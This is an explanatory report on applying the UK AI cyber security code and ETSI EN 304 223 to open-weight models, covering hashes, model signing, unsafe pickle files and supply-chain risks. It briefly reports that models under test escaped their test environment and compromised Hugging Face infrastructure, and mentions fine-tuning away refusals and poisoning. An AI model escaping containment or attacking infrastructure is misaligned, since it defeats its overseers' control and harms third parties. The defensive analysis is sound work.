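# Applying security obligations to open-source AI models: which developer provisions fit and which do not

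## What do AI security codes ask of developers, and what does an open release change?

A security code for AI lists duties for the organisations that build and run AI systems, to keep attackers from corrupting, stealing or hijacking those systems. The United Kingdom's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary one, the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. It applies to AI systems in general, including generative ones such as chatbots, but not to academic work on systems that will not be deployed.

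Many of the duties fall on the developer, meaning whoever creates or adapts a model. It is easy to see how these duties apply to a company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access to it. Other developers publish their models for download. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run, copy and modify the model without asking anyone. The developer cannot monitor, update or switch off those copies, yet several of the Code's duties depend on its being able to. DSIT acknowledged that some provisions for developers "are less applicable to AI systems involving open-source models", but the Code does not list which ones. DSIT referred developers to a separate implementation guide for that.

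### Roles, phases and verbs

DSIT sorts the parties around an AI system into five groups. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System Operators embed or deploy it in their own infrastructure, or do this for others under contract. Data Custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data, and End-users use the finished system. Affected Entities are people or other technologies that may never interact with the system but are indirectly affected by it. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a bank that trains and runs a fraud detector is both a Developer and a System Operator.

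The definitions of Developer and System Operator both expressly include open-source models, so publishing a model does not exempt anyone. A company that downloads a model and trains it further has adapted it, which makes that company a Developer too. The academic exemption is narrower than it looks, because a university group that uploads its weights for general use cannot control whether somebody deploys them. Businesses that only offer or sell models made by others are unlikely to be in scope, which seems to exclude a website that only stores weights for download.

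DSIT groups the duties under 13 principles, spread over five phases of a system's life. Each principle contains numbered provisions, and the standards body ETSI (2025) counts 72 of them in its own version.

| Phase | Principles | Some of what a developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4: awareness, design, threats, human responsibility | Train staff; analyse threats such as data poisoning (planting malicious data in a training set); tell operators about threats it cannot resolve |
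| Secure development | 5–9: assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | Protect confidential data and weights; publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities; test models before release |
| Secure deployment | 10: communication with users | Give operators the information they need to guide their users |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12: updates, monitoring | Provide security updates and notify operators; watch for changes in behaviour |
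| Secure end of life | 13: disposal | Securely delete data and configuration details when retiring a system |

In the provisions, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A "shall" in a voluntary code has no legal force, but an organisation that skips one cannot fairly claim to follow the Code. The distinction matters for open models because the Code only recommends monitoring a model's performance over time, which an open release makes very hard, but requires notifying operators of security updates, which is hard for a different reason.

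### From consultation to European Standard

The UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI*, a consultation that ran from 15 May to 9 August 2024, proposed writing the voluntary Code first and then using it to build a global technical standard. The draft drew on guidelines for secure AI development that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on the subject, issued in November 2023 and 19 international partners endorsed. According to DSIT, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The draft had 12 principles, as UKAuthority's *DSIT publishes code of practice for cyber security of AI* reported, and the final Code has 13. The changes after the consultation included additions on decommissioning AI systems, the subject of Principle 13, according to the Center for Cybersecurity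 Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*.

DSIT took the text to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, one of three bodies the EU officially recognises for making European standards. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted a revised text on 8 December 2025 as a full European Standard, EN 304 223, also titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives 31 December 2025 as the start of its validity and lists no directive or regulation behind the standard.

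Both ETSI texts keep the sentence about open-source models, replacing "the Code" with "the present document", but they weaken the reference to guidance that follows it. DSIT told developers to use the implementation guide to "confirm what requirements are specified" for different types of system. ETSI offers "further information and guidance" in a technical report, TR 104 128, which it lists among the references not needed for conformance. An assessor working from the European Standard therefore learns that some provisions apply less to open models but has no binding text that specifies which ones.

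The guide's wording also softened between versions. DSIT commissioned the original from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software company Kainos. His *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* says stakeholders should follow the Code's recommendations unless the type of model makes them "not applicable", and it specifies where a provision has a restricted scope. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the version that became TR 104 128, instead makes an exception for recommendations that are "not appropriate" and only "provides guidance" on scope. A developer can use the facts of a release to check whether a recommendation is applicable, but whether it is appropriate is a judgement on which two assessors may well differ.

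EN 304 223 mentions open source once more, in provision 5.2.1-4.1 on checking and cleaning data, which refers the reader to clause 5.2.2 "for relevant provisions for open source". Clause 5.2.2 covers infrastructure and contains nothing on open source. The preceding provision refers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause covers the supply chain, including models that are poorly documented or secured. The two clause numbers are most likely swapped. Even if they were corrected, the reader would find rules for organisations that use other people's models, but none for developers that release models.

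DSIT has promised to revise the UK Code and its guide to mirror the ETSI texts, and in January 2026 the trade association techUK expected the update "soon" (*ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, 2026). In May 2026 the Code's landing page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still showed no change since the day of publication. Later government announcements have dealt with other matters. The measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, concern the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, the reporting of AI incidents and the use of AI in cyber defence. The January 2025 text therefore appears to be current. Because DSIT has promised to mirror ETSI, anyone who wants better wording on open models has to get it into the European text first.

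### What an open release contains

The glossaries of the Code and EN 304 223 do not define "open-source". Sotiropoulos prefers "open-access" in the guide but does not define it either. The lack of a definition causes trouble because releases vary widely in what they contain. A release includes at least the weights, and a developer may add the code that runs the model, the code that trained it, the training data or a description of it, and documentation. A licence states what recipients may do with these materials.

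An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whatever else the developer publishes. An open-source model has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it, though people disagree about whether the developer must also release the training data and code. The two categories overlap but are not the same. If a company posts its weights under a licence that forbids commercial use, the model is open-weight, but few would call it open-source.

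For security duties, whether users can download the model matters much more than its licence. A licence can forbid a hospital to modify a model, but it doesn't let the developer see whether the hospital has done so. The company with the non-commercial licence is therefore in the same position as one with the most permissive licence, though the Code's sentence, read literally, helps only the second. But a developer that publishes the weights and withholds the training data still has confidential data to protect.

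DSIT's wording, which refers to AI systems "involving" open-source models, can also cover too much. In one of the four scenarios Sotiropoulos uses to illustrate the provisions, a mid-size software company takes an open-access classification model, trains it further on additional data, and hosts the result as a fraud detection service. This system involves an open model, but the company runs it, sees every transaction that goes in, and can quickly replace the model. The origin of the weights should therefore not reduce the company's obligations under any provision.

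### Hosted and downloaded models

Two other scenarios in the guide show the difference in control. In one, a technology company builds a large language model and sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the company's servers. In the other, a small organisation develops a language model for legal and contract work, releases it as an open-access model and earns its income from support agreements. A law firm combines that kind of model with its confidential case files, and a rural development organisation uses one to advise farmers on crops and pests.

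The API company receives every input, so it can log requests, slow down a customer who sends suspiciously many, and notice when the model starts to behave oddly. When the law firm runs its copy on its own machines, the inputs stay there, and the developer learns only what the firm chooses to report. The firm probably downloaded the model to keep its case files confidential.

Customers of the API company can modify the model only as far as the company's interface allows. The law firm can fine-tune its copy (train it further on its own material), compress it to run on cheaper hardware or merge it with another model. If the licence permits, it can also share the modified model. After several such changes, the version in use may be very different from anything the original developer tested.

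The two differ most in their ability to withdraw a model. If the API company finds a serious flaw, it can take the model offline, and every customer loses access to the flawed version at once. The legal-model developer can delete the files from its own page and post a corrected version, but the old version will still work wherever somebody has stored a copy.

Many arrangements fall in between. A developer may publish its weights and also host the model, which gives it full control over the hosted copy but none over the others. When a cloud company hosts weights that somebody else published, the cloud company sees the inputs but the original developer does not. Some developers ask people to register before downloading, which gives them a list of first recipients but not of anyone who got the files from those recipients. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a particular duty in the Code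 applies to a particular running copy than whether the Code applies to "an open model".

### Three ways a duty can fail

An open release can defeat a developer's duty in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

Under provision 12.4, Developers and System Operators should monitor the performance of their models over time to detect changes in behaviour that affect security. The developer of the legal model has no access to the copy the law firm runs, so only the firm can monitor it.

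*The developer does not know every operator.* Provision 3.2 requires that security threats the developer cannot resolve be communicated to System Operators so that they can analyse their own systems. If the developer discovers such a weakness after release, it can write to customers with support agreements, but it has no contact details for the rural organisation that downloaded the model last spring. The second half of Provision 11.1 raises the same problem. The developer can produce and post a security update without knowing who the operators are, but it cannot notify those it does not know about. It can publish a notice instead, but some operators will not see it.

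Under provision 5.4.2, developers shall put proportionate protections in place where training data or model weights "could be confidential". Guarding weights against theft achieves nothing once they are on a public website. The provision needs no rewording for this case, because published weights are not confidential and the duty therefore no longer covers them. It still covers training data that the developer has not published.

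A duty that meets none of these obstacles applies to an open developer exactly as it applies to any other. Provision 9.1, which requires developers to test models before releasing them, is one such duty, because the developer still has the only copy and doesn't need to know anything about its future operators. Timing matters because, until publication, the weights are as secret and as fully under the developer's control as those of any hosted model.

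The test covers whether a developer can perform a duty, not whether it should have made itself unable to. Publishing weights is a choice, and one could argue that a developer who gives up the means of monitoring a model should answer for the consequences. The sentence about open-source models does not address that argument.

### Attacks on a model and misuse of a model

The Code is about attacks on AI systems, such as poisoning the training data, tampering with the weights, stealing them, or slipping instructions into a document that the model will read. Misuse is a separate problem, in which the system works as built but someone uses it to write phishing emails or spread false news. The government made this distinction at the start, when it limited the work in the Call for Views to risks to AI and set aside wider issues such as safety and "the cyber security risks that stem from AI".

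Sotiropoulos places misuse outside the guide's scope but notes that security and safety overlap, and names seven security measures that could also help against misuse: human oversight, access control with rate-based permissions, threat modelling, risk assessment, documenting and monitoring prohibited uses, monitoring and logging, and rate limiting. The API company can use all seven. A developer whose weights are public can still do threat modelling and risk assessment before release, and can document which uses it prohibits. But rate limiting, access control, logging and checking whether users respect the prohibitions all need a server that requests pass through. Ordinary security therefore gives a hosted service some protection against misuse, and an open release loses much of that protection even when the developer meets every security duty it still can.

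The same change to a model can lead to either misuse or a security problem. Suppose somebody downloads a model, trains it to stop refusing harmful requests, and uses the result for fraud. This is misuse, since nobody's system has been broken into. If that person instead uploads the altered file under the original developer's name and a hospital installs it, the hospital is the victim of tampering, and duties about authenticity and the supply chain apply.

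Despite the general exclusion a few pages earlier, ETSI's guidance includes safeguards against phishing and misinformation campaigns in the risk assessment it recommends for open-access models. ETSI will address such misuse further in a technical report, TR 104 159, which it announced in January alongside the European Standard (ETSI, 2026). The report will apply the same principles to generative AI, with deepfakes, misinformation and disinformation among its main subjects.

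## What does the UK guidance say about open models, provision by provision?

Developers of open models have to work out from the examples in the implementation guide which requirements apply to them, because Sotiropoulos did not write the guide as a list of exemptions. For nearly every provision, he describes the threat behind it and proposes one to three controls, which are practical measures that help to meet it. He then illustrates each control in four scenarios: the fraud detection company, the company that sells API access, the small organisation that releases a legal model, and an organisation such as a hospital or local council that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model through an API.

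Provision 6.4, on publishing a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, is a typical case. It applies in all four scenarios, and only the formality differs. The chatbot's builder can start from the NCSC's toolkit. The fraud detection company and the API company follow an international standard, ISO/IEC 29147. The small organisation puts a policy on its website with a contact email address and promises to respond within 48 hours.

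### One scenario for three organisations

The open-access scenario covers the publisher of the legal model, which is a Developer in the Code's terms; the law firm, which is a System Operator; and the rural organisation, which is both because it develops and uses its model. But each control has only one open-access entry, and Sotiropoulos usually writes it with the publisher in mind.

He does this even where the Code places the duty on System Operators. Provision 7.4 requires System Operators to tell End-users about a model update before it happens. In the open-access entry, a notice goes on the repository's changelog and mailing list, as a publisher would do. The law firm also has to tell its own lawyers that their research tool is about to change, but it gets no advice on that.

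The table gives his most specific answers for this scenario. A hash, which appears in two rows, is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

| Provision | Duty | Proposal for the open-access organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Assess needs and risks before building | Cover misuse of open components in the risk assessment; formal governance framework "not applicable" |
| 3.1.2 | Manage the risks of functions the system does not need | Disable uses other than legal work; governance approval of threat models "not applicable" |
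| 3.2 | Pass on threats the developer cannot resolve | Inform users about misuse and recommend safeguards |
| 4.2 | Make outputs easy for people to assess | Offer an API that can return legal answers with references |
| 4.5 | Make users aware of prohibited uses | State them in the licence and documentation; fine-tune the model to block them; watermark its output |
| 5.2 | Track and secure assets | Keep a register of model versions; use hashes to detect changes to public files |
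| 5.4 | Protect sensitive data | Encrypt training data; set alerts for high-volume downloads |
| 6.2 | Protect an API from attack | Rate limits and API gateway "not applicable"; give customers guidelines on monitoring |
| 6.4 | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Give a contact address and respond within 48 hours |
| 7.1 | Secure the software supply chain | Produce signed inventories of components; formal frameworks "not applicable" |
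| 7.4 | Announce model updates | Post a notice and offer a pre-release version for testing |
| 8.1.2 | Release hashes of model components | Post them on model hubs, the organisation's website and its code repository |
| 8.2 | Document public training data | Make contributors record where a dataset came from and how they filtered it |
| 9.1 | Test before release | Run the same kinds of test as the API company; publish a summary |
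| 9.3 | Share test findings with operators | Post a summary in community forums; give customers details on request |
| 9.4.1 | Prevent unintended influence over the system | Develop or encourage plug-ins that restrict inputs |

### What "not applicable" covers

Sotiropoulos proposes about 70 controls under the first nine principles, which cover design and development. He marks five of them "not applicable" in the open-access scenario.

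Two of the five, rate limiting and an API gateway, belong to provision 6.2. Rate limiting caps the number of requests a customer can send, and an API gateway is a server that checks and logs requests before they reach the model. He gives no reason, but presumably the organisation has no interface to protect. If so, the two entries add nothing to the Code, because 6.2 already begins "If a Developer offers an API". Under that wording, a company is exempt only if it has no API, whether or not it publishes its weights.

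In the other three cases the reason is the organisation's size. Under 2.1, the control is a formal risk management framework tied into the organisation's governance, but the small team only has to describe its risk assessment process on its wiki. Under 3.1.2, larger organisations need a completed threat model before their governance body approves a deployment, while the small one can use standard templates in a free diagram tool. Under 7.1, the API company adopts ISO 28000, a standard for security management, whereas small organisations "can consult" such standards and the NCSC's guidance.

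All three exemptions depend on the developer's size, not on whether it publishes its weights, so a large company that releases its weights could claim none of them. Size also affects several entries that don't go as far as "not applicable". Under 4.1, for example, testing whether human reviewers judge the model's outputs correctly is "a nice to have for a small organisation". The entries on secure coding (1.2.2), the permissions an AI system receives (2.6) and independent security testers (9.2.1) also mention resources.

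Asking less of a small team is reasonable, since the Code also covers individuals who build models on their own. But DSIT's sentence was about open-source models, and because the developer in the scenario is both small and open, readers cannot tell which of the two matters. No scenario covers large companies that publish weights. They release models like the small organisation but are staffed like the API company, so they have to combine two sets of answers and decide which to follow when the two conflict.

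The size exemptions also fit badly with the guide's own rule, which ties exceptions to the type of model. Sotiropoulos says it may matter whether an organisation develops its own model, uses somebody else's or fine-tunes one. He does not mention the organisation's size or whether it publishes the result. A strict reading of the rule also allows exceptions only to "recommendations", yet 2.1, 3.1.2, 6.2 and 7.1 are all "shall" provisions. He may have used "recommendations" loosely.

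He sets aside individual controls, never a whole provision. Each of the four provisions has at least one other control that still applies to the open-access organisation. Under 6.2 that control is behavioural analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in the requests a model receives. The API company runs the analysis itself, while the open-access organisation gives its customers guidelines for doing so. The first nine principles therefore contain no provision that a developer may skip because its model is open.

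Openness adds work under provision 8.1.2, which requires Developers to release hashes for any model components they make available to others. Sotiropoulos marks this "not applicable" for the chatbot, presumably because its builder doesn't give the model to anyone. The API company keeps its hashes internally and supplies them only when another party, such as a cloud platform acting as a reseller, hosts the model. The open-access organisation has to publish them in three places.

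### Publishing instead of notifying

Some of the entries suit an open release well. The open-access organisation publishes information that a hosted company would send to its customers. It posts release notes on security updates to the changelog and the mailing list (10.2.2), and a summary of the security tests alongside the model (9.1). The entry for provision 9.3 is the most developed because it separates the public from paying customers. Everybody can read a summary of the findings in community forums, and customers can ask for a fuller report with proposed mitigations. This is practical because the organisation knows who holds its support agreements.

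Sotiropoulos also treats the community around the model as a resource. Outside contributors who offer a dataset must fill in a template with its web addresses and collection dates before the team accepts it (8.2.1). Volunteers help with red teaming, which means attacking the model to find its weaknesses (9.1), and the team hires professionals only "if resources allow" (9.2.1). The organisation keeps a public log of changes to prompts, weights and configurations, including who made each one (8.3). A company that hosts its own model could also keep such a log, but would have little reason to make it public.

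These entries are useful because they clarify what counts as communicating with operators the developer does not know, which the Code leaves open. They are less helpful on whether those operators ever see the notice.

### Inconsistencies in the scenario

Under 4.2, the open-access organisation offers an API that can return answers to legal queries along with the principles or past cases behind them. Under 6.2, it needs neither rate limits nor a gateway. But if outside customers use that API, the condition in 6.2 is met and both controls become relevant. The two entries are compatible only if the API is software that the organisation ships with the model and the law firm runs on its own machines. Sotiropoulos may have meant that, but he doesn't describe it.

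Other entries are written as if the publisher controls what happens after the download. Under 3.1.2, the publisher should "disable general purpose or other use" so that the model serves only legal work. Under 4.5, it should fine-tune the model to detect and block prohibited uses. Before release, a publisher can train a model to refuse certain requests, which will benefit operators who leave the model unchanged. But anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with further training, so "discourage" would be more accurate than "disable" or "block". The first half of the 4.5 entry is more realistic because the publisher only has to state in its licence and documentation that misinformation campaigns and phishing are prohibited.

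Under 4.3, on technical support for human oversight, the safety features that the organisation trains into its model may include "logging flagged outputs". A model can flag an output, but the software around it has to keep the log, and the law firm controls that software. The entry on 9.4.1 is worded more carefully. The organisation can "develop or encourage" plug-ins that restrict what users type, which allows for somebody else writing them and operators choosing whether to install them.

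The cross-references also cause problems. For provision 9.4, on preventing people from reverse engineering the non-public parts of a model, the open-access organisation follows the API company's approach with help from the community. The API company checks that its model's outputs don't repeat memorised training data or reveal clues about how its weights are configured. Checking for training data still makes sense, and Sotiropoulos notes that the threat can affect "open source" models when developers release only some parts. But checking for clues about the weights is pointless, because anyone can download them.

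Similarly, under the third control in 5.4, the organisation sets alerts for "high volume downloads indicating potential data exfiltration", meaning theft of data. These alerts make sense on the server that holds the training data, but on the model's public download page, many downloads would mean that the release was a success. The control covers "proprietary model weights" as well as data, and the open-access entry does not specify which files to watch.

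The entries on recovery show how much wording matters. Under 6.5, if someone reports poisoned data, the organisation stops accepting contributions, returns to an earlier version of the model and tests it before "redeployment". That describes a service the organisation runs itself. Under 5.3.1, in a similar case, it rolls back and will "release a new version", which is as far as a publisher's control goes. If Sotiropoulos had used the second wording throughout, several of these problems would disappear.

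### ETSI's version

ETSI published its adaptation in May 2025. It kept the four scenarios, all five "not applicable" entries, and the remark that testing human reviewers is "a nice to have". The API still appears under 4.2. ETSI also changed many references to UK guidance to "national guidelines", which makes the text easier to use elsewhere in Europe but does not affect open models.

ETSI also added definitions, including some from product safety such as "harm", "hazard" and "hazardous situation". It still did not define "open-access", although one of the four scenarios depends on the term.

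A new note under provision 6.2 is relevant to open releases. ETSI writes that rate limiting "can be relevant to other types of interfaces such as a user ...". If the publisher of the legal model puts a demonstration page on its website where visitors can try the model, the note suggests that the publisher should consider limiting how fast they can send questions. The open-access entry for rate limiting, a page earlier, still reads "Not applicable".

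Another change looks like an editing mistake. For provision 7.1, Sotiropoulos advised the open-access organisation to use scanning tools for language models if it fine-tunes an existing one. In ETSI's version, the organisation uses the scanners "to finetune the foundational model", but scanners look for vulnerabilities and cannot fine-tune anything. The new wording also drops the original condition, which usefully limited the advice to organisations that build on somebody else's model.

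The specification text that ETSI quotes also helps to explain the misdirected reference on open source in the European Standard. In the April 2025 specification, the provision on checking and cleaning data already ended with "See principle 6 for relevant provisions for open source". DSIT's original provision, 5.4.1, had no such reference, so ETSI introduced the error when it adapted the Code and kept it when it replaced the principle numbers with clause numbers. A reader who follows the reference in the guide reaches the two entries that mark rate limits and gateways "not applicable", and neither is about cleaning data.

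### How much weight the examples can bear

Both versions of the guide describe the examples as neither exhaustive nor "limitative", and organisations may meet a provision in other ways. "Not applicable" therefore means only that a measure would not suit a particular hypothetical organisation. This makes the inconsistencies less serious, because nobody has to follow an entry that makes no sense for their release. For example, a developer of an open model can ignore the advice to disable general-purpose use, manage the risk differently and still meet provision 3.1.2.

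If the examples are only illustrations, the guide is also much less useful for the purpose DSIT gave it, because developers cannot use them to confirm which requirements apply to an open model and have nothing else to consult. Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify conformity with each provision, since standards bodies have their own process for writing such specifications. ETSI is a standards body, but it also declared verification out of scope in its version.

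That work has gone into a separate conformity assessment specification, TS 104 216, which was in development when Wired-Gov, a public-sector news service, reported on the new European Standard. The guide's examples could still influence the specification, because both versions describe the guide as a possible basis for test scenarios and test plans. If the drafters turn the open-access entries into tests without correcting them, an assessor could mark a publisher down for failing to block uses it cannot block.

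## Which obligations apply fully before the weights are published?

Until it publishes the weights, the developer of an open-source model has as much control over the model as any other developer would, so the provisions on its internal work apply in full. Most of them are requirements, but DSIT worded 8.1.1, 8.2.1, 8.3 and the second half of 8.1 as recommendations.

| Provision | What the developer does before release | What an open release changes |
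|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | Keep an audit trail of models, datasets and prompts | Operators have to log how they run their own copies |
| 2.4 | Assess the security of components made by others | A flaw in a component reaches every downloader |
| 5.1, 5.2 | List assets and their dependencies; track and authenticate versions | Old versions stay in use, so the records have to cover them |
| 5.4 | Protect sensitive data from unauthorised access | Nothing, for data the developer keeps private |
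| 5.4.1 | Check and clean data | Operators have to check what users type |
| 6.1 | Control access to models, data and pipelines | The account used for publishing needs the same control |
| 6.3 | Keep development in a separate environment | Non-public training data still has to stay there |
| 7.1 | Follow secure supply chain processes | The developer becomes a supplier to people it doesn't know |
| 8.1, 8.1.1 | Document design, data sources, limits and maintenance plans | Publication is the only way to reach unknown operators |
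| 8.1.2 | Compute hashes of model components | Anyone may need them, so they have to be public |
| 8.2, 8.2.1 | Record where public training data came from | Outsiders may want to search the record |
| 8.3 | Log changes to prompts and configuration | The log covers only the defaults the developer ships |

Parts of provisions 2.3, 5.4.1 and 8.3 concern a model in use, and the developer can carry out those parts only for copies it runs itself. DSIT allowed for this in 5.4.1, under which developers check data and inputs "based on their access" to them.

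### Errors that nobody can recall

A developer cannot withdraw a flawed model from people who have already downloaded it, and some of them will have passed it on. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main website for sharing models, says that individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other developers' models now determine "a meaningful portion" of what typical users can run.

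*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a sentiment classification model with more than 655,000 downloads, although a security scanner has flagged its file for code that could run on loading. The paper reports references to the model in 449 code repositories, 24 models fine-tuned from it, and 82 applications on Hugging Face. Five of the repositories ship the model inside production-ready software packages. If the publisher deleted the original, the fine-tuned models and those packages would remain.

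An open developer should therefore put most effort into the duties that determine what ends up in the published file: checking components (2.4), cleaning data (5.4.1), securing the supply chain (7.1) and controlling who can change the model (6.1). Cleaning a dataset after release does not fix the copies people have already downloaded, whereas the developer can finish an incomplete asset inventory later with little harm. Protecting confidential data under 5.4 also takes more than securing the server, because a model can memorise parts of its training data, and once the weights are public, anyone can try to extract those parts for as long as they like.

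Provision 6.1 covers "APIs, models, data, and training and processing pipelines", and Sotiropoulos tells the open-access organisation to restrict access to its training data and to model tuning. Neither mentions the account the organisation uses to upload its releases. Whoever controls that account can replace the model for every future downloader, so the account needs at least as much protection as the training server. Under 6.3, Sotiropoulos suggests releasing approved models through automated scripts. This reduces manual mistakes, but the script then holds the upload credentials and becomes a target.

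### What a hash proves

SHA-256, the hash algorithm Sotiropoulos gives as an example for provision 8.1.2, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces it.

The developer computes a hash of the final weights file and publishes the hash. The law firm downloads the weights, runs the same algorithm on its copy and compares the two hashes. If they match, the firm has the file from which the published hash was computed, so nothing damaged or altered it on the way.

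DSIT says 8.1.2 is meant to let others verify the "authenticity" of components, but a hash can't do that alone. Suppose an attacker steals the password to the developer's account on a model hub, uploads altered weights and posts their hash beside them. The law firm's check would still pass, because the posted hash matches the altered file.

An attacker who breaks into the hub could do the same to many developers at once. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. But if the escaped models had replaced weights, hashes kept only on the hub would not have helped detect the change.

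This is why it makes sense to publish the hash in three places, as Sotiropoulos advises. An attacker then has to change it on the hub, the developer's website and the developer's code repository to avoid a mismatch. The protection depends on the three places having different credentials and on downloaders checking the hash somewhere besides the hub.

### What a signature adds

A developer can add a digital signature by signing the hash with a private key that only the developer has. The developer publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. An attacker who takes over the hub account can replace the weights, the hash and the signature file, but cannot produce a signature that passes the check without the private key. Signatures are also easier for a recipient such as the law firm, which needs a trustworthy copy of the public key once instead of a trustworthy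 hash for every new release.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed tools for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the signature format in June. A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. An OMS signature file lists each file with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list, so verification fails if an attacker swaps the tokenizer, even if the weights are unchanged.

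Developers can sign with ordinary certificates, with a bare key pair or through Sigstore, a free service that replaces the long-term key with a login. The developer logs in through an identity provider, and the recipient specifies which identity and provider to expect. This suits small organisations because they have no long-term private key to store or lose. However, anyone who takes over the login can sign as the developer, so the login should not share a password or recovery address with the hub account.

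A valid signature doesn't show that the model is safe, or even that it is the one the developer meant to train. If an intruder alters the weights on the training server before the developer signs them, the altered model will still have a valid signature. Maruseac and colleagues therefore recommend signing during training and verifying at each later step: when the model is uploaded to a hub, when it is selected for an application, and before anyone builds another model on top of it.

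NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its own catalogue, NGC, but recipients may not check the signatures. Nguyen and colleagues searched 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories for recurring ways in which programmers use flagged models, and found none that included a check on where the model came from. Their method would miss a check that only a few programmers wrote, and people who use flagged models may be less careful than others. Still, a developer who signs a release shouldn't assume that many recipients will verify it, and should put the verification command in the installation instructions.

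### Compressed copies

Even a recipient who verifies signatures may be running a file the developer never signed. Many people use quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Third parties often make these versions, and the developer's original signature doesn't cover them. A third party can sign its own version, but that signature only shows who made the file, not that it is a faithful compression of the original.

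The alternative is to repeat the compression and compare the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, and found usable files in 198. None of the 198 recorded enough information for an outsider to reproduce its file exactly. The source materials were available for 148 of them, but none of these recorded the build environment, such as the compiler settings. GGUF has no field for that information, which partly explains why no repository recorded enough.

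The obstacle to reproducing compressed files is mostly incomplete record-keeping. Liu and Tsai took four repositories whose publishers had disclosed their inputs, supplied the missing settings themselves, and reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit on standard PC processors.

Under the Code, anyone who compresses a model has adapted it, which makes them a Developer who must publish hashes under 8.1.2. The original developer has no duty regarding that copy, but it can help by releasing the most popular compressed sizes itself, signing them and recording how it made them.

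### Model files that can run code

Some model file formats can harm a computer as soon as someone opens the file. Much AI software is written in Python, and for years developers usually saved models in Python's *pickle* format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Its maker can include instructions that call other functions on the computer, such as ones that delete files or download malware, and these run when someone opens the file without restrictions.

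The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed in 2022, removes this risk. A safetensors file contains a short description of the weights, such as their names and dimensions, followed by the numbers themselves. The loading software only copies numbers into memory, so the file cannot start a program.

The safer format became Hugging Face's default in 2023, but according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), only 6.6% of the models released with weights used it. That figure counts an abandoned experiment the same as a model with a million users, so it is probably a poor measure of what people download.

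Scanners look for dangerous files on the hub. As of January 2026, a database run by the security company Protect AI listed 16,977 models with unsafe loading, hidden backdoors or unsafe operations at run time. Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in more than 5,000 public code repositories, and a further 419 models that other developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones. A flag means that a scanner found a threat in the file, but it doesn't prove an attack. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research in which well-hidden pickle code evaded current scanners.

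In the guide, Sotiropoulos treats unsafe files as something to scan for in models taken from others, under 2.4 and 7.1. The Code doesn't mention file formats. A publisher can spare every recipient this risk by converting its weights to a safe format before release. This probably brings more benefit for less work than any measure in this part of the Code, and a future version of 7.1 or 8.1.2 could name it.

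A model download can contain malware even if the weights file is safe. On 7 May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter project. AI Shield Daily's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026) reported that the repository had reached the top of the site's trending list and had been downloaded about 244,000 times. The attackers persuaded users to run a script by hand instead of loading the model in the normal way. The script installed a program that stole browser passwords, cookies and encryption keys. There were presumably fewer victims than downloads, since only users who ran the script were infected.

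Converting the weights to safetensors would not have prevented this attack, because the harmful code was in the script. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) points out that anyone can open an account on the hub under any display name, so the attackers didn't need to break into OpenAI's account. If OpenAI signed its releases, a user who knew this and checked for the signature would have noticed the fraud. The simplest protection for a small publisher is a link from its own website to its genuine repository.

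### Bills of materials

A machine-learning bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a model's components: the base model, datasets, software libraries, versions and licences. It is close to the inventory, including "interdependencies", that developers must keep under 5.1, except that others can read it. Sotiropoulos advises the open-access organisation to sign and publish its list. If somebody later finds a backdoor in a popular base model, the law firm can search the lists for its models and learn within minutes whether it is affected. This is especially useful when the developer has no way to warn the firm directly.

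Two widely used standards for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX 3.0, now have fields for AI. But *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and attributes this to low awareness, immature tools, competing standards and the manual work of keeping inventories up to date.

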